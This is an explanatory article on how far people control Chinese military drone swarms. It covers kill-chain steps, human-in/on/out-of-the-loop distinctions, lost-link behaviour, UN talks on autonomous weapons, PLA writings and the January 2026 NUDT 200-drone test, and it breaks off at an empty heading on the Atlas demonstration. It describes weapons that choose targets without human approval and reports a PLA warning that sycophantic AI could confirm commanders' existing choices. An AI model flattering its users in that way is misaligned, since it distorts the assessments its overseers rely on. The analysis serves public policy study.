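# Human control in Chinese drone swarms and China's position on lethal autonomous weapons

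## What human control of a drone swarm means

A drone swarm is a group of drones that use software to share information and divide tasks among themselves, without a pilot for each aircraft. Chinese military institutes and companies have displayed swarms in which one person supervises up to 200 aircraft, software identifies the target, and the drones keep working when the radio link fails. At the United Nations, Chinese diplomats say weapons must stay under human control. In 2018 they called for a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing or producing them. Whether these swarms are compatible with that position depends on what the operator, who gives a swarm its task and watches over it, still decides and when.

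### Swarms, light shows and piloted drones

Experts have not agreed on a definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, proposed a working definition of a swarm as several robots that coordinate their actions to reach a common goal. Some experts cited in the study would call two machines a swarm, while others would require at least forty.

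Drones count as a swarm when they respond to one another. Intel flew 1,218 drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics, a record at the time, but an external computer commanded every one of them and the drones made no decisions themselves. If a drone drops out of a show like that, it leaves a gap in the picture, whereas in a swarm another drone can take over its job. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli acknowledge that an observer who does not know the algorithms will struggle to tell a swarm from a centrally controlled group.

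A remotely piloted drone is the opposite case, since a crew flies the aircraft and aims its weapons. By one estimate in the same study, keeping a single American Predator in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. Swarm designers want one person to direct many aircraft instead. Most of what armies have today falls in between, and RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary from a British defence institute, describes it more plainly as one operator with many platforms. A 2007 forecast put the limit at five vehicles per person, but according to RUSI it is now possible for one person to direct 100 drones. The number of attacks one person can properly judge is probably much smaller.

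### The kill chain

The military term for the steps in attacking a target is the kill chain: detect, identify, select, authorise, engage and assess. Suppose an operator sends 40 drones, some with cameras and some with warheads, to destroy an air-defence radar vehicle hidden somewhere in a wide valley.

To *detect* the target, the drones split the valley among themselves and search it. Software flags anything that is shaped like a vehicle or emits a radar signal. One person could hardly watch 40 video feeds at once, so in practice software does this step. To *identify* what they have found, the drones compare the image with examples from training and report, say, an 87 per cent match with a radar vehicle. The score measures resemblance, so a decoy or a civilian lorry with a mast may get the same score. The operator can look at the picture and disagree with the identification.

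Suppose the drones have found three objects: a radar vehicle in the open, another beside a village, and a missile launcher nobody expected. To *select* is to decide which of them the swarm will attack. The operator might do this by pointing to the vehicle in the open. If the software instead ranks the three objects and picks the top one, the target selection is autonomous. To *authorise* is to give permission to use force. The operator can do this for each target, or a commander can do it for the whole mission before take-off, in which case nobody gives permission during the flight.

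Once the swarm has permission to *engage*, the drones work out which of them will strike and from which side. They may follow a lead drone or bid for the job in a kind of auction. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe this division of labour. A person decides on the target and authorises the swarm as a whole, and the swarm picks the attackers by distance and payload. Much of what developers advertise as autonomous decision-making is this kind of task allocation, which does not change who chooses the target. Finally, a camera drone passes over the target to *assess* the damage. If the vehicle survived, somebody or something has to decide on a second strike, which again raises the question of permission.

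### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe the operator's place in this chain. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. The drones circle, send the operator a picture of the radar vehicle and wait for approval. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The drones send a warning that they will strike in 20 seconds, and they strike unless the operator cancels the attack. With a human *out of the loop*, the system selects and attacks targets, and no person can intervene.

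If the operator does nothing, a swarm with a human in the loop does not attack, but one with a human on the loop does. On-the-loop supervision therefore depends on the operator's time and attention. If ten drones each report a target within the same minute, the operator has six seconds for each. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, citing research on automation, also warn that operators who can leave a system alone for long periods may lose track of the situation and become complacent.

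The most precise official definitions of these distinctions are in the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is a type of autonomous weapon that lets a person intervene and stop the attack. These three categories correspond fairly closely to having a human in, out of and on the loop. However, American policy has never required a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows all three arrangements. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days,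 according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, so the definitions given here are those of 2023.

### Before launch, in flight, and after the link fails

A person can control a swarm at different times, and the labels above cover only part of this. Before launch, planners can fix the class of target, the area and a time limit. For example, they can limit the swarm to attacking one type of radar vehicle, inside one valley, for the next 30 minutes. The US Air Force had to think this way when it tested Perdix, a swarm of 103 very small drones released from military aircraft. Planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but no such plans could exist because the drones worked out their own paths in the air. The planners had to learn to ask for a "box" of airspace instead.

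Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give some grounds for saying that a person who sets the class of target and the area to search controls the attack. In their account of military practice, many people shape an attack long before anyone fires, by gathering intelligence, proposing targets and choosing weapons, and a debate about only the last decision leaves out most of this. The US Department of Defense's definitions suggest otherwise. Under them, a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks can be a target that an operator has selected, but a model of tank cannot. An operator who orders an attack on "radar vehicles of this type" has therefore set limits but not yet selected a target.

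The directive helps reconcile the two views. Under it, the department counts some missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will see only the chosen target. The same reasoning applies to a swarm. If good intelligence places one radar vehicle in a small valley and the drones have ten minutes to search it, an operator who names the class of target comes close to naming the vehicle. This is no longer true if the drones search a whole province for six hours. Human control therefore depends partly on the size of the search area and the length of the mission, and a description of a swarm is incomplete without them.

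During the flight, the operator can approve or veto the drones' actions, redirect the drones or recall them. In CODE, an American research programme, the drones proposed actions and a supervisor approved them, rejected them or told the group to collect more data. All of this requires a working radio link. An enemy can jam the link or destroy the equipment, and links also drop out without enemy interference.

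When a drone or swarm loses contact with its operator, people control it only through what they set beforehand. The drones in a swarm may still be in touch with each other, so the swarm can keep working as a group. What a drone or swarm does after losing contact is called its lost-link behaviour, and designers usually choose among five options.

| Lost-link behaviour | What the drones do | Who chooses the target |
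|---|---|---|
| Return | Fly back to the launch point or another safe place | Nobody; there is no attack |
| Loiter | Circle and try to restore contact | Nobody, unless contact returns |
| Land | Come down where they are or at a set place | Nobody; there is no attack |
| Continue the task | Carry out the last order | A person, if the order named a particular vehicle; software, if it named only a class |
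| Choose new targets | Search for and attack objects that no person has picked | Software |

An on-the-loop swarm set to "continue the task" becomes an out-of-the-loop swarm as soon as jamming cuts its link to the operator. This leaves little to the software if the operator has already marked the vehicle to be struck. But if the order is to search a valley and destroy whatever fits a description, the software chooses the targets and nobody can intervene.

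The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft to be designed so that, if they lost communications, they could attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected. The corresponding paragraph of the current directive, issued in 2023, sets the broader condition that the weapon have no mode of operation in which it is meant to work as an autonomous one. A swarm that picks its own targets when it loses contact has such a mode, even if an operator supervises it closely while the link holds. The 2023 directive also requires a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area to stop or ask the operator, and without a link it can only stop. None of this binds China, but it shows that a government can write rules for what a weapon does when it loses contact.

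### The CCW and its consensus rule

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty to which states have so far attached five protocols on particular weapons. The treaty has 128 states parties (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the detailed work and has been drafting elements of a possible instrument in a document known as the rolling text. Both bodies decide by consensus, which gives any state an effective veto, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026).

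The CCW's consensus rule shaped the outcome of its Review Conference in November 2026. A clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". By half past three in the morning on the last night, the drafters had replaced it with "elaborate" and deleted the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status remains open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition.

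The talks also lack an agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), the most common definition is close to the American one, which covers weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human input. This includes equipment that armies have used for decades. China's definition is far narrower, because a weapon must have five characteristics at once to qualify. States also use the phrase "human control" without agreeing on what it requires. Two governments can both promise to keep weapons under human control when one means that a person must approve every strike and the other means only that a person can stop the weapon.

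### What the evidence on Chinese swarms can show

Almost all public information about Chinese swarms comes from people with a reason to impress. State television footage can show a launcher, drones leaving it and sometimes an explosion, but viewers cannot tell which steps were done by software and which by a technician off camera, or how many attempts came before. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025) recounts a May 2021 report by the state broadcaster CCTV on a test of a launcher able to fire up to 200 fixed-wing drones. An air force professor told CCTV that the test was an important step towards a "true swarm", which suggests that he did not think the PLA (the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces) had one yet. The launcher's capacity also does not prove that 200 drones flew together, let alone that they cooperated.

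Visitors to air shows can inspect real aircraft, but the performance figures in the brochures are the seller's claims. Ditter warns that production statistics do not reveal what the PLA can field, because the same drone can do very different jobs with different programs. How a drone behaves when it loses its communications link, in particular, depends on software settings that photographs cannot show.

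Technical papers give better evidence of whether a person or the software picks the target, because engineers have to set out what their algorithm optimises and what happens when communication fails. But most of the results come from simulations with simplified enemies and sensors, and publication does not show that any drone in service runs the code. Patents are even weaker evidence of capability, because they record what an inventor wants to protect, and the invention may never be built.

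Military writings show how Chinese officers and academics think about the operator's role, but they are not orders, and their authors disagree with each other. Some of their evidence is also borrowed. Ditter describes a 2022 article in a Chinese ordnance journal on the weakness of American warships against swarms. Its key figure, that on average 2.8 of eight attacking drones get through, came from simulations at the US Naval Postgraduate School. The article shows what its authors found persuasive, but very little about Chinese drones.

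## What Chinese military authors say the operator should do

Chinese military authors largely agree that a person should give a swarm its task and that software should work out how to carry it out. They say much less about who approves a strike. Ditter's study, written for the American defence research organisation CNA, covers Chinese writings from 2020 to 2024 in the PLA's professional journals, the defence industry's technical journals, and media that the PLA or the Communist Party controls. Ditter summarises and quotes what officers and engineers have published but does not count how many hold each view, so the study does not establish which view prevails.

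Ditter's main finding on autonomy is that the PLA is developing autonomous swarms and has begun to use drone swarms in exercises. Ditter also reports that Chinese authors expect drones to make operator training easier, but quotes no passage about who must approve an attack. The closest is a 2022 article on naval drones, whose three authors have a command ship direct the drones and receive their images and data. People on the ship would see the whole picture, but Ditter's account of the article doesn't cover permission to fire.

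Wu Minwen, a senior colonel who teaches at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, goes further towards delegation. Wu lists "algorithmization" among the advantages of swarms over single drones, meaning that large amounts of information are left to algorithms and microprocessors, which gives the swarm abilities that a human operator lacks. In the kill chain, this covers detecting and identifying targets but need not include selecting them or authorising an attack. Wu sees a danger that an enemy could decipher the algorithms, and proposes better encryption to prevent it. In the passages Ditter quotes, Wu does not discuss whether the software might choose the wrong target.

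### High-level decisions and "key events"

In a 2023 article in PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong of the PLA's National Defence University came closest to defining the operator's job. Their article covers more than swarms. It discusses a commander who directs a group of drones from a crewed aircraft or vehicle, and asks how much "human intervention" (人工干预) the group needs. They argue that a commander who did everything by hand while also operating a vehicle would be overloaded, and the mission might fail. They therefore want software to assess threats, draft plans and turn the commander's intentions into instructions for each drone, so that the commander can concentrate on "high-level decisions and the confirmation of key events" (高层次决策和关键事件确认).

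How much control the operator has over strikes depends on what counts as a key event. If every strike is one, a person approves each attack and is in the loop. If the term means something rarer, such as a change of mission, the drones could attack many targets without a person's approval. Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong do not define the term. They cite a foreign system that lets one commander manage several drones and prompts them for confirmation at key decision points, but they do not say whether firing a weapon is such a point. They also present confirmation as something a commander should have time for, not as a requirement before drones fire.

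The same authors distinguish three levels of control over a drone. A crewed unit may only receive the drone's sensor data, may also control its payload, or may control both its payload and its movements. They think a higher level is not always better. For example, an artillery unit that needs a drone only to find targets would work less well if it also had to fly the drone. They treat the degree of human control as a question of efficiency and do not mention the law of war or escalation in their article.

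Other PLA authors give people a part in choosing targets, the *select* step. Writing about precision strikes in PLA Daily (2021), they describe using software's analysis of sensor data and intelligence together with human thinking and experience to determine which targets matter most, such as the core of an enemy's command system. Under this arrangement, an officer could choose between several candidates or glance at the software's first choice and agree.

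A later article in the newspaper, from New Year's Eve 2024, drew attention abroad because its authors insisted that AI cannot replace human decision-making. The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) quoted a translation saying that AI must remain "a tool guided by human judgment". According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), the preferred model is one in which humans plan and AI executes. This model fits a human in the loop or out of it. An officer could do the planning by naming a type of vehicle and a search area before launch, and the swarm could then find and destroy such vehicles without further contact.

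The state electronics company CETC showed a concept at the Zhuhai air show in which the person's role is clearer. In *在珠海航展走进未来无人化战场*, Ma, a reporter for the newspaper Global Times, compared it to a strategy computer game in which the player picks the units, then the target, and the program organises the attack. If the target is a particular vehicle, a person has selected it and the software only divides up the work. But this is a journalist's comparison based on a company's display, and it leaves open what happens if the chosen vehicle has moved or the drones find two that look alike.

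### The case for giving software more to do

Weak radio links are the most frequently cited technical reason for autonomy, and the one most directly relevant to the strike decision. In *Key Technologies for Loitering Munition Swarm Systems*, Zou, Chang and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on swarms of loitering munitions, drones that circle over an area and then crash into a target. They write that these swarms must cope with weak communications (弱信息联通) and weak onboard computing in real combat. Weak computing makes the communications problem harder to solve, because a drone that is cut off has little computing power to recognise a target by itself.

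Chinese research on defence against swarms supports the same conclusion. The engineers whose work Ditter summarises would start jamming an enemy swarm's links to its ground stations and between its drones when it is 200 to 50 kilometres from its target. One team observes that a swarm with blocked communications is "limited or even useless". Officers who plan to jam an enemy's swarm will presumably expect the enemy to jam theirs. This is a good reason to let a swarm continue without its operator, but not necessarily to let it choose targets, since a person may have marked one before the link failed.

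Speed is the second reason. Zhao Xiangang and Lü Cong warn that drones will not keep up with a fast-changing battle if they depend entirely on people in a crewed vehicle. They also say that the drones of 2023 had little intelligence or autonomy, so they are calling for the machines to be improved. In 2017, the Jamestown Foundation's *Swarms at War* reported that PLA strategists already foresaw semi-autonomous or fully autonomous swarms.

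A third argument is that large swarms of cheap drones could win by quantity. Authors in PLA Daily made this argument in March 2026, according to McCauley (2026) in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*. They cited Lanchester's square law, a simple model of combat in which a force's strength is the effectiveness of one unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. The number is squared because each extra unit adds to the force's fire and also spreads the enemy's fire more thinly. By this law, 200 drones are as strong as 100 drones that are each four times as effective.

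The law assumes that all the units can attack at the same time, which they can't do if an operator has to approve each attack separately. If the operator needs ten seconds to judge each attack, approving 200 attacks takes more than half an hour. Most of the swarm would spend that time waiting, and its numerical advantage would shrink. A single approval would avoid the delay, whether it covered a group of drones attacking the same ship or 200 drones each looking for a separate target, but in the second case the operator would not have judged the targets.

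The PLA Daily authors did not draw this conclusion. In the summary by McCauley, a former US intelligence officer, they still reserve three jobs for people: strategic judgement, planning objectives and responding to sudden developments. McCauley thinks such passages raise doubts about how much autonomy the PLA will allow, and that relying on human control could make autonomous systems less effective. This may be right, but a commander could do all three jobs without approving individual strikes.

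Finally, operators are in short supply. In *有人/无人机智能协同*, a 2024 review, Lü, Ran and colleagues from Beihang University and CETC point out that some drones still need two or more operators each. At that rate, 200 drones would need at least 400 people. Software that flies the aircraft and divides up the work removes most of this burden and might also reduce the training operators need. But operators still have to tell a military lorry from a civilian one, which becomes harder as the number of drones grows.

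### The case for keeping a person in command

PLA Daily has published a growing number of articles that give a human commander the final decision over AI, or the responsibility for it. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and found that such articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI, intelligent warfare or unmanned systems also increased, from 967 to 2,513, so the share that made this point grew only from just under 5 per cent to about 6 per cent.

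Lim identified these articles by keywords such as "the commander decides", "humans bear final responsibility" and "human-in-the-loop". The total therefore combines articles about who makes a decision with articles about who answers for it, and it cannot show how many authors want a person to approve each strike. Lim also finds that when the newspaper's authors discuss humans in, on and out of the loop, they describe commanders delegating limited autonomy and keeping the authority to intervene, as a human on the loop does.

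These authors usually justify human control on the grounds that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. This is a strong reason to have a named officer answer for a swarm, but a weaker one for making that officer approve every attack. Commanders already answer for artillery shells and minefields they no longer control. The argument from responsibility alone would not rule out an officer accepting responsibility at launch for everything a swarm does in the next hour.

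In Lim's count, articles use the language of military operations more than twenty times as often as the language of Party control, even though the army belongs to the Communist Party. Lim warns against reading too much into this, because the two are hard to separate in the PLA. An author who defends the commander's authority may also be defending the officer corps against political interference, without saying so.

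A more concrete concern is that AI will make mistakes. The New Year's Eve article argued that AI works within the limits of its algorithms and often lacks originality, whereas a commander can respond to events and exploit an enemy's weaknesses. According to Lim, other PLA Daily authors warn that a model trained on unbalanced data might direct fire at secondary targets. They also describe systems with "high score, low ability", which do well in tests because the tests resemble their training. For example, a swarm that recognised radar vehicles perfectly on a test range could fail to recognise an enemy's vehicles if they were painted or covered differently.

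Keeping a person in command does not solve the problem if that person accepts the software's output without question. PLA Daily has also published a warning about AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to produce the answers its users want. According to the South China Morning Post, the concern is that such a model could distort assessments, leave out alternatives and confirm a choice the commander had already made. The warning is about generative AI used in headquarters, for example to assess intelligence or run war games. But if those systems help write a swarm's orders, they could introduce mistakes before take-off, when human control is supposed to be strongest.

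Arguments about law and escalation are easier to find in Chinese diplomacy than in these military texts. In its submission under UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, for example, China asks states to respect international humanitarian law and avoid misjudgement.

### Where the authors pull apart

The sharpest contrast is between two Chinese navy articles that appeared together in English in April 2024. Erickson (2024) introduces the first as a sober account of what AI can and cannot do in combat. The second, *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024), praises unmanned forces. The introduction credits these systems with "eliminating the need for command and control", though this English summary may be blunter than the original. The second article's lead author, Zhao Xiangang, is probably the same Zhao Xiangang who co-wrote the 2023 article on key events. If so, Zhao has stressed the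 commander's role in one article and independence from command in another. *Dominating the Battlefield* belonged to a series explaining Xi Jinping's call to speed up the development of unmanned forces, which may account for its enthusiasm.

Authors also differ on how soon machines can take over. Ditter cites specialists from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences who wrote in 2024 that unmanned equipment was not yet ready to replace most soldiers. Political pressure could speed up the change. Lim discusses an argument by three American researchers that China's leaders do not fully trust their officers and may use AI to compensate. There is almost no support for this idea in PLA Daily, and the researchers were writing about decision-support software, not swarms. Still, leaders have less reason to insist on their officers' judgement if they doubt it.

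### Official policy and the missing rule

The clearest official statement came on 11 March 2026, when defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin said that people must keep control of all relevant weapon systems, as Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reported. Jiang was answering a question about American demands for unrestricted military use of AI, and did not say what an operator must do to keep control.

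PLA Daily has a lower status. It is the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and Lim notes that nothing appears in it without authorisation. Its articles therefore show what the military leadership is willing to endorse in public, but they do not bind units in the field. Journal articles by professors and engineers carry even less authority. No published PLA rule appears to require a person to approve a swarm's strike, but the PLA keeps its combat regulations secret, so an unpublished rule may exist.

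A civilian document gives some idea of what Chinese engineers regard as normal. Universities and drone companies drafted the Chinese Institute of Command and Control's *Collaborative awareness, decision-making, and control for unmanned systems* (2025), a voluntary standard for unmanned systems in general. The standard refers to enemies and battlefields but does not mention weapons. It calls for software to perform "target ranking" (目标排序), which means filtering possible targets and ranking them by their value, the situation and the system's own abilities. In an armed swarm, this would be most of the *select* step.

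The drafters also require "independent survival when cut off from the network" (断网独立生存能力). A drone that loses contact must be able to continue its preset task using stored knowledge and its own sensors. This is the "continue the task" option, and the drafters make no exception for tasks that involve force. The system must also be capable of "continuous evolution", using data from past missions to improve its own rules. Evolution is one of the five characteristics by which China defines an unacceptable autonomous weapon, though the drafters may not mean the same thing by the word.

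The standard gives operators a terminal for monitoring the system, giving orders, receiving warnings and intervening, but no clause requires the system to wait for their approval. Its performance measures include how often the system detects targets, how many tasks it completes and how quickly it replans, but none covers how well the operator understands or controls the system. The standard also does not specify how an operator should intervene with a drone that has lost its network connection.

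## The January 2026 test: one soldier and 200 drones

On 20 January 2026, a CCTV defence programme showed a swarm test by the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), the PLA university where Wu Minwen teaches. According to the broadcast, one person could control more than 200 drones, and the drones could plan their own routes under electronic interference. Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026), in the Asia Society newsletter *PLA Watch*, give the date as 20 January. *China’s AI Drone Swarm Test Redefines Battlefield Autonomy*, a blog post from the training company AI CERTs, gives 23 January, the day the South China Morning Post reported the test. None of these accounts dates the flights.

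Most English-language coverage is based on the Post's report. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) is a syndicated summary of that report, which NDTV also carried. 3DTested's *China reveals 200-strong AI drone swarm*, copied from Tom's Hardware, also relies on the Post, and the trade site DroneXL cites the Post and NDTV. Repetition across these outlets therefore doesn't make the claims more credible.

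### The vehicles, the drones and the operator

The drones came from launch vehicles called Swarm I, each of which can fire 48 fixed-wing drones, according to 3DTested. A swarm of more than 200 therefore needs at least five vehicles. The PLA had already shown Swarm I at the Zhuhai air show in 2021. The new part was what the Post called an "intelligent control module", which let the drones divide the work among themselves.

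CCTV's main claim, in the Post's translation, was that "a single person can control a swarm of more than 200 fixed-wing drones". This describes the system's capability and doesn't specify how many drones flew in the test. Rediff describes the footage as showing more than one researcher watching the live status of an unspecified number of "multiple drones" on a screen.

Other reports went beyond the claim and described footage. 3DTested wrote that CCTV had shown a single soldier controlling 200 drones, and DroneXL wrote that the broadcaster had aired footage of one operator directing them. AI CERTs said the operator used a tablet but cited no source. The broadcast may have included such footage, but the syndicated summary does not mention any.

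Chinese developers had flown swarms of this size before. *Review on current status and technology method of unmanned swarm test evaluation* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) lists Chinese flights of 67 fixed-wing drones in 2016 and 119 in 2017. Yicai Global reported that CETC, the state electronics company, set a national record in May 2018 by launching 200 at once. In DroneXL's view, the explicit claim about jamming set the NUDT test apart from earlier Chinese displays.

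Two hundred drones is a large number for one operator. In an American test that Ma described, one operator used three attack drones to hit three targets, and in the Chinese Atlas demonstration of March 2026, one technician controlled 96 drones. These ratios mainly measure how much of the flying the software does. DroneXL thinks the NUDT operator acts as a mission commander, who sets objectives and watches the drones' status while algorithms handle routes, collision avoidance and the division of tasks. The Chinese military commentator Shao Yongling, whom Ma quotes on the American test, likewise says people could hardly control a large swarm directly if the drones did not coordinate by themselves.

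This dependence on software also limits what the operator can do when something goes wrong. A pilot can take over one drone if its software fails, but nobody can take over 200 flight paths at once, as DroneXL points out. The operator could only order the whole swarm, or large parts of it, to do something such as turn back, and those orders would depend on the same software.

CCTV attributed the swarm's "strong autonomous intelligence" to extensive offline training in simulators and real flights. "Offline" presumably means that the software learned before the mission rather than during it. Simulators let developers repeat a situation thousands of times without losing aircraft, while real flights expose the software to wind, radio delays and poor sensor data. The reports do not say how the developers divided the training between the two, or whether it included telling military targets from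 civilian objects. They also do not say whether the software keeps learning in service, which would be relevant to "evolution", one of China's five characteristics.

### What the drones negotiate

Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at NUDT's school of intelligent science, told CCTV that each drone carries "an intelligent algorithm" and that the drones become a swarm through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". Xiang did not explain in the quoted remarks how the negotiation works, but engineers outside NUDT have described the general principle. *集群系统智能协同IOODA技术体系架构与关键技术* (Dong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the core of swarm cooperation as each drone exchanging information with a limited number of neighbours. No drone has to keep track of all 200. The group uses these exchanges to build a common picture of the situation, make joint decisions and plan routes.

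Suppose an operator has ordered such a group to destroy a particular radar vehicle. Drones A and B carry warheads and are three and five kilometres away. Drone C is one kilometre away but carries a camera instead of a warhead. Each drone calculates how much distance and battery power the strike would require and sends the result to its neighbours. A needs less than B, so A attacks while C watches the target and B stays in reserve. If the enemy shoots A down, B takes over without waiting for the operator. This example uses a simple auction, and Xiang's team may use another method.

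In this example the drones negotiate which of them scout, which strike and what route each takes, but a person has chosen the target. The same calculation can also determine what the swarm attacks. If the scouts find eight vehicles and the swarm has warheads for only five, the calculation determines which five it attacks. An operator who approved all eight has at least judged each of them. If the software drew up the list, it has also selected the targets, though its developers might call the whole process a division of labour.

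In the Post's account, some drones scout, some jam or act as decoys, and others attack. CCTV said each drone could switch between such roles. A drone without a warhead can do little damage, so either every drone is armed or the switching has limits that CCTV left out. If all are armed, a drone that the operator sent to look for something could attack it a few minutes later. The operator would be in the loop if the switch to attack required permission, but the syndicated report does not mention such a requirement.

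According to AI CERTs, NUDT's researchers described the operator's role as "human-on-the-loop". The phrase appears in neither Xiang's quoted remarks nor the Post's syndicated account, so it is poor evidence of how the university sees the operator's role.

### How long 200 approvals would take

Approving each attack separately would slow a swarm of this size, even if the operator judged very quickly. If each decision took five seconds, approving 200 attacks would take about 17 minutes. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour, the top speed that 3DTested gives for the newer Swarm II, covers almost 28 kilometres in that time. The last drones in the queue would have to circle, probably within range of the enemy's air defences, while their targets drove away.

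Five seconds is also very little time to judge an attack. It may be enough to recognise a warship on the open sea, but hardly enough to check whether a lorry is military and who is standing next to it. At 30 seconds each, 200 approvals would take 100 minutes, and some of the drones might run out of power first.

The operator can save time by approving more than one drone's attack at a time. The table is for a hypothetical attack by the 200 drones on 20 targets, with ten drones per target and five seconds per approval.

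| What the operator approves | Approvals | Total time | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone's attack | 200 | 16 min 40 s | Routes and timing |
| Each target | 20 | 1 min 40 s | Also which drones attack which target |
| One task for the whole group, such as "destroy the air defences in this area" | 1 | 5 s | Also which objects count as targets, and in what order to attack them |

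Approving each target saves 15 minutes, and a person still judges everything the swarm attacks. The operator doesn't choose which of ten identical drones strikes, but that hardly matters to anyone on the ground. A single approval for the whole group saves less than two minutes more, and the operator no longer decides whether a particular object is a military target, whether it is too close to a house, or whether it needs a second strike.

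A commander who gives only one approval can spend much longer on it. An hour with maps and intelligence reports might be worth more than 200 hurried looks at a screen, especially if the commander uses it to exclude villages and roads from the search area. But the commander would be judging the area as it was before the attack, and would not know if a bus drove into it afterwards.

The PLA could also use more people. Ten operators, each handling 20 attacks, could approve 200 separate attacks in 100 seconds. That would still take far fewer people than 200 pilots. The one-to-200 ratio is therefore partly a choice about how closely people should check the attacks.

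CCTV's claim that one person can "control" the swarm could fit any of the three rows in the table. DroneXL's description of a mission commander fits the last row best, but that description is the site's interpretation of the test.

### What the swarm does under interference

Xiang told CCTV that the team had developed an anti-jamming algorithm and tested it under electromagnetic interference. According to the Post's summary, drones with this algorithm could still "autonomously plan flight paths and conduct swarm coverage searches". In a coverage search, the drones spread out so that together they see a whole area.

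The swarm therefore keeps flying, plans its own routes and continues searching. Xiang did not say that it keeps formation. The phrase "precise formations" in the Post's report comes from a general description of swarms, and the drones may need to spread out to search anyway. Xiang also did not claim that the drones attack under interference. The same broadcast presented attack as one of the swarm's roles, so the omission could be an accident of editing, but that is not enough reason to assume that they do.

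The claim fits the lost-link behaviour "continue the task", where the task is searching. The reports do not make clear whether drones that find a radar vehicle during a search would record its position and wait for the link to return, or strike it. A Northwestern Polytechnical University team has simulated drones that hunt a target under jamming, as DroneXL (2026) reported, but that is a different project.

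The operator may not have lost contact during the test. 3DTested added that the drones can continue "even without contact from an operator", and its headline made the same claim. This inference is plausible, since a drone that plans its own route needs an operator less, but it goes beyond Xiang's quoted words. Interference can affect several parts of a drone. In a Chinese aeronautics journal, Zhao and Tong list jammed radio links, failed positioning, radar interference and false targets among the problems that drones face.

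These cases differ greatly in how much control the operator keeps. If the interference only disrupts satellite navigation, the drones may have to navigate by camera, but the operator can still watch and recall them. If it cuts the link to the operator but leaves the links between the drones intact, the swarm can go on negotiating and nobody can stop it. If it also blocks the links between the drones, negotiation ends as well, and each drone has to rely on its last instructions and its own sensors. Even then, the drones could continue a search if they had divided up the area beforehand.

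### Doubts about the test

DroneXL suspects that the test took place in easy conditions, with clear skies, few obstacles and coordinates mapped in advance. The drones also faced no enemy fire. The site bases its suspicion on how such demonstrations usually work, not on inside knowledge of this one, but the assumption is reasonable because CCTV edited the broadcast to impress.

As with any televised swarm, viewers could not tell whether the drones coordinated with each other in flight or followed routes that engineers had programmed before take-off. A more convincing test would let outsiders move the target after launch or remove some drones at random, and then show how the swarm responded. Such a test could disprove CCTV's claim that the drones reassign tasks.

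AI CERTs notes that the PLA has not published the strength of the jamming, the frequencies it covered or the number of drones lost. Without these figures, "tested under interference" could mean a weak, distant transmitter or the kind of jamming an army would use in war. The losses matter because a search can look successful even if a quarter of the drones have dropped out.

Chinese specialists have similar complaints about swarm testing in general. Zhao and colleagues write that its indicators are unclear, its standards vague and its methods outdated, though they submitted their review in 2022 and practice may have improved since. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports that CETC, which builds swarms itself, warned in September 2026 that many people are easily impressed by hundreds of drones flying together, and that looking impressive is not the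 same as being effective in combat. The company wants evaluators to examine qualities such as survivability, situational awareness and decision-making.

The test also came from a university, so it does not show that any combat unit has the system. Morris and colleagues report that the PLA has made drone warfare part of its annual training, but their example from the same month is a navy unit practising defence against waves of attack drones, a very different task from one soldier commanding 200.

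The largest gap on human control concerns the strike. The syndicated report describes an attack role for some of the drones, but no target, no explosion and no moment when an operator gave or refused permission.

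## The Atlas demonstration: software identifies the target

On 25 March 2026, two months after the NUDT broadcast, state broadcaster CCTV released footage of what it called the first full-process demonstration of Atlas, a Chinese drone swarm system. The swarm searched a test range, found a command vehicle among three similar-looking targets and hit it. An engineer announced that the swarm had identified the vehicle by itself. CCTV did not say whether a person had approved the strike.

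### The vehicles and their crew

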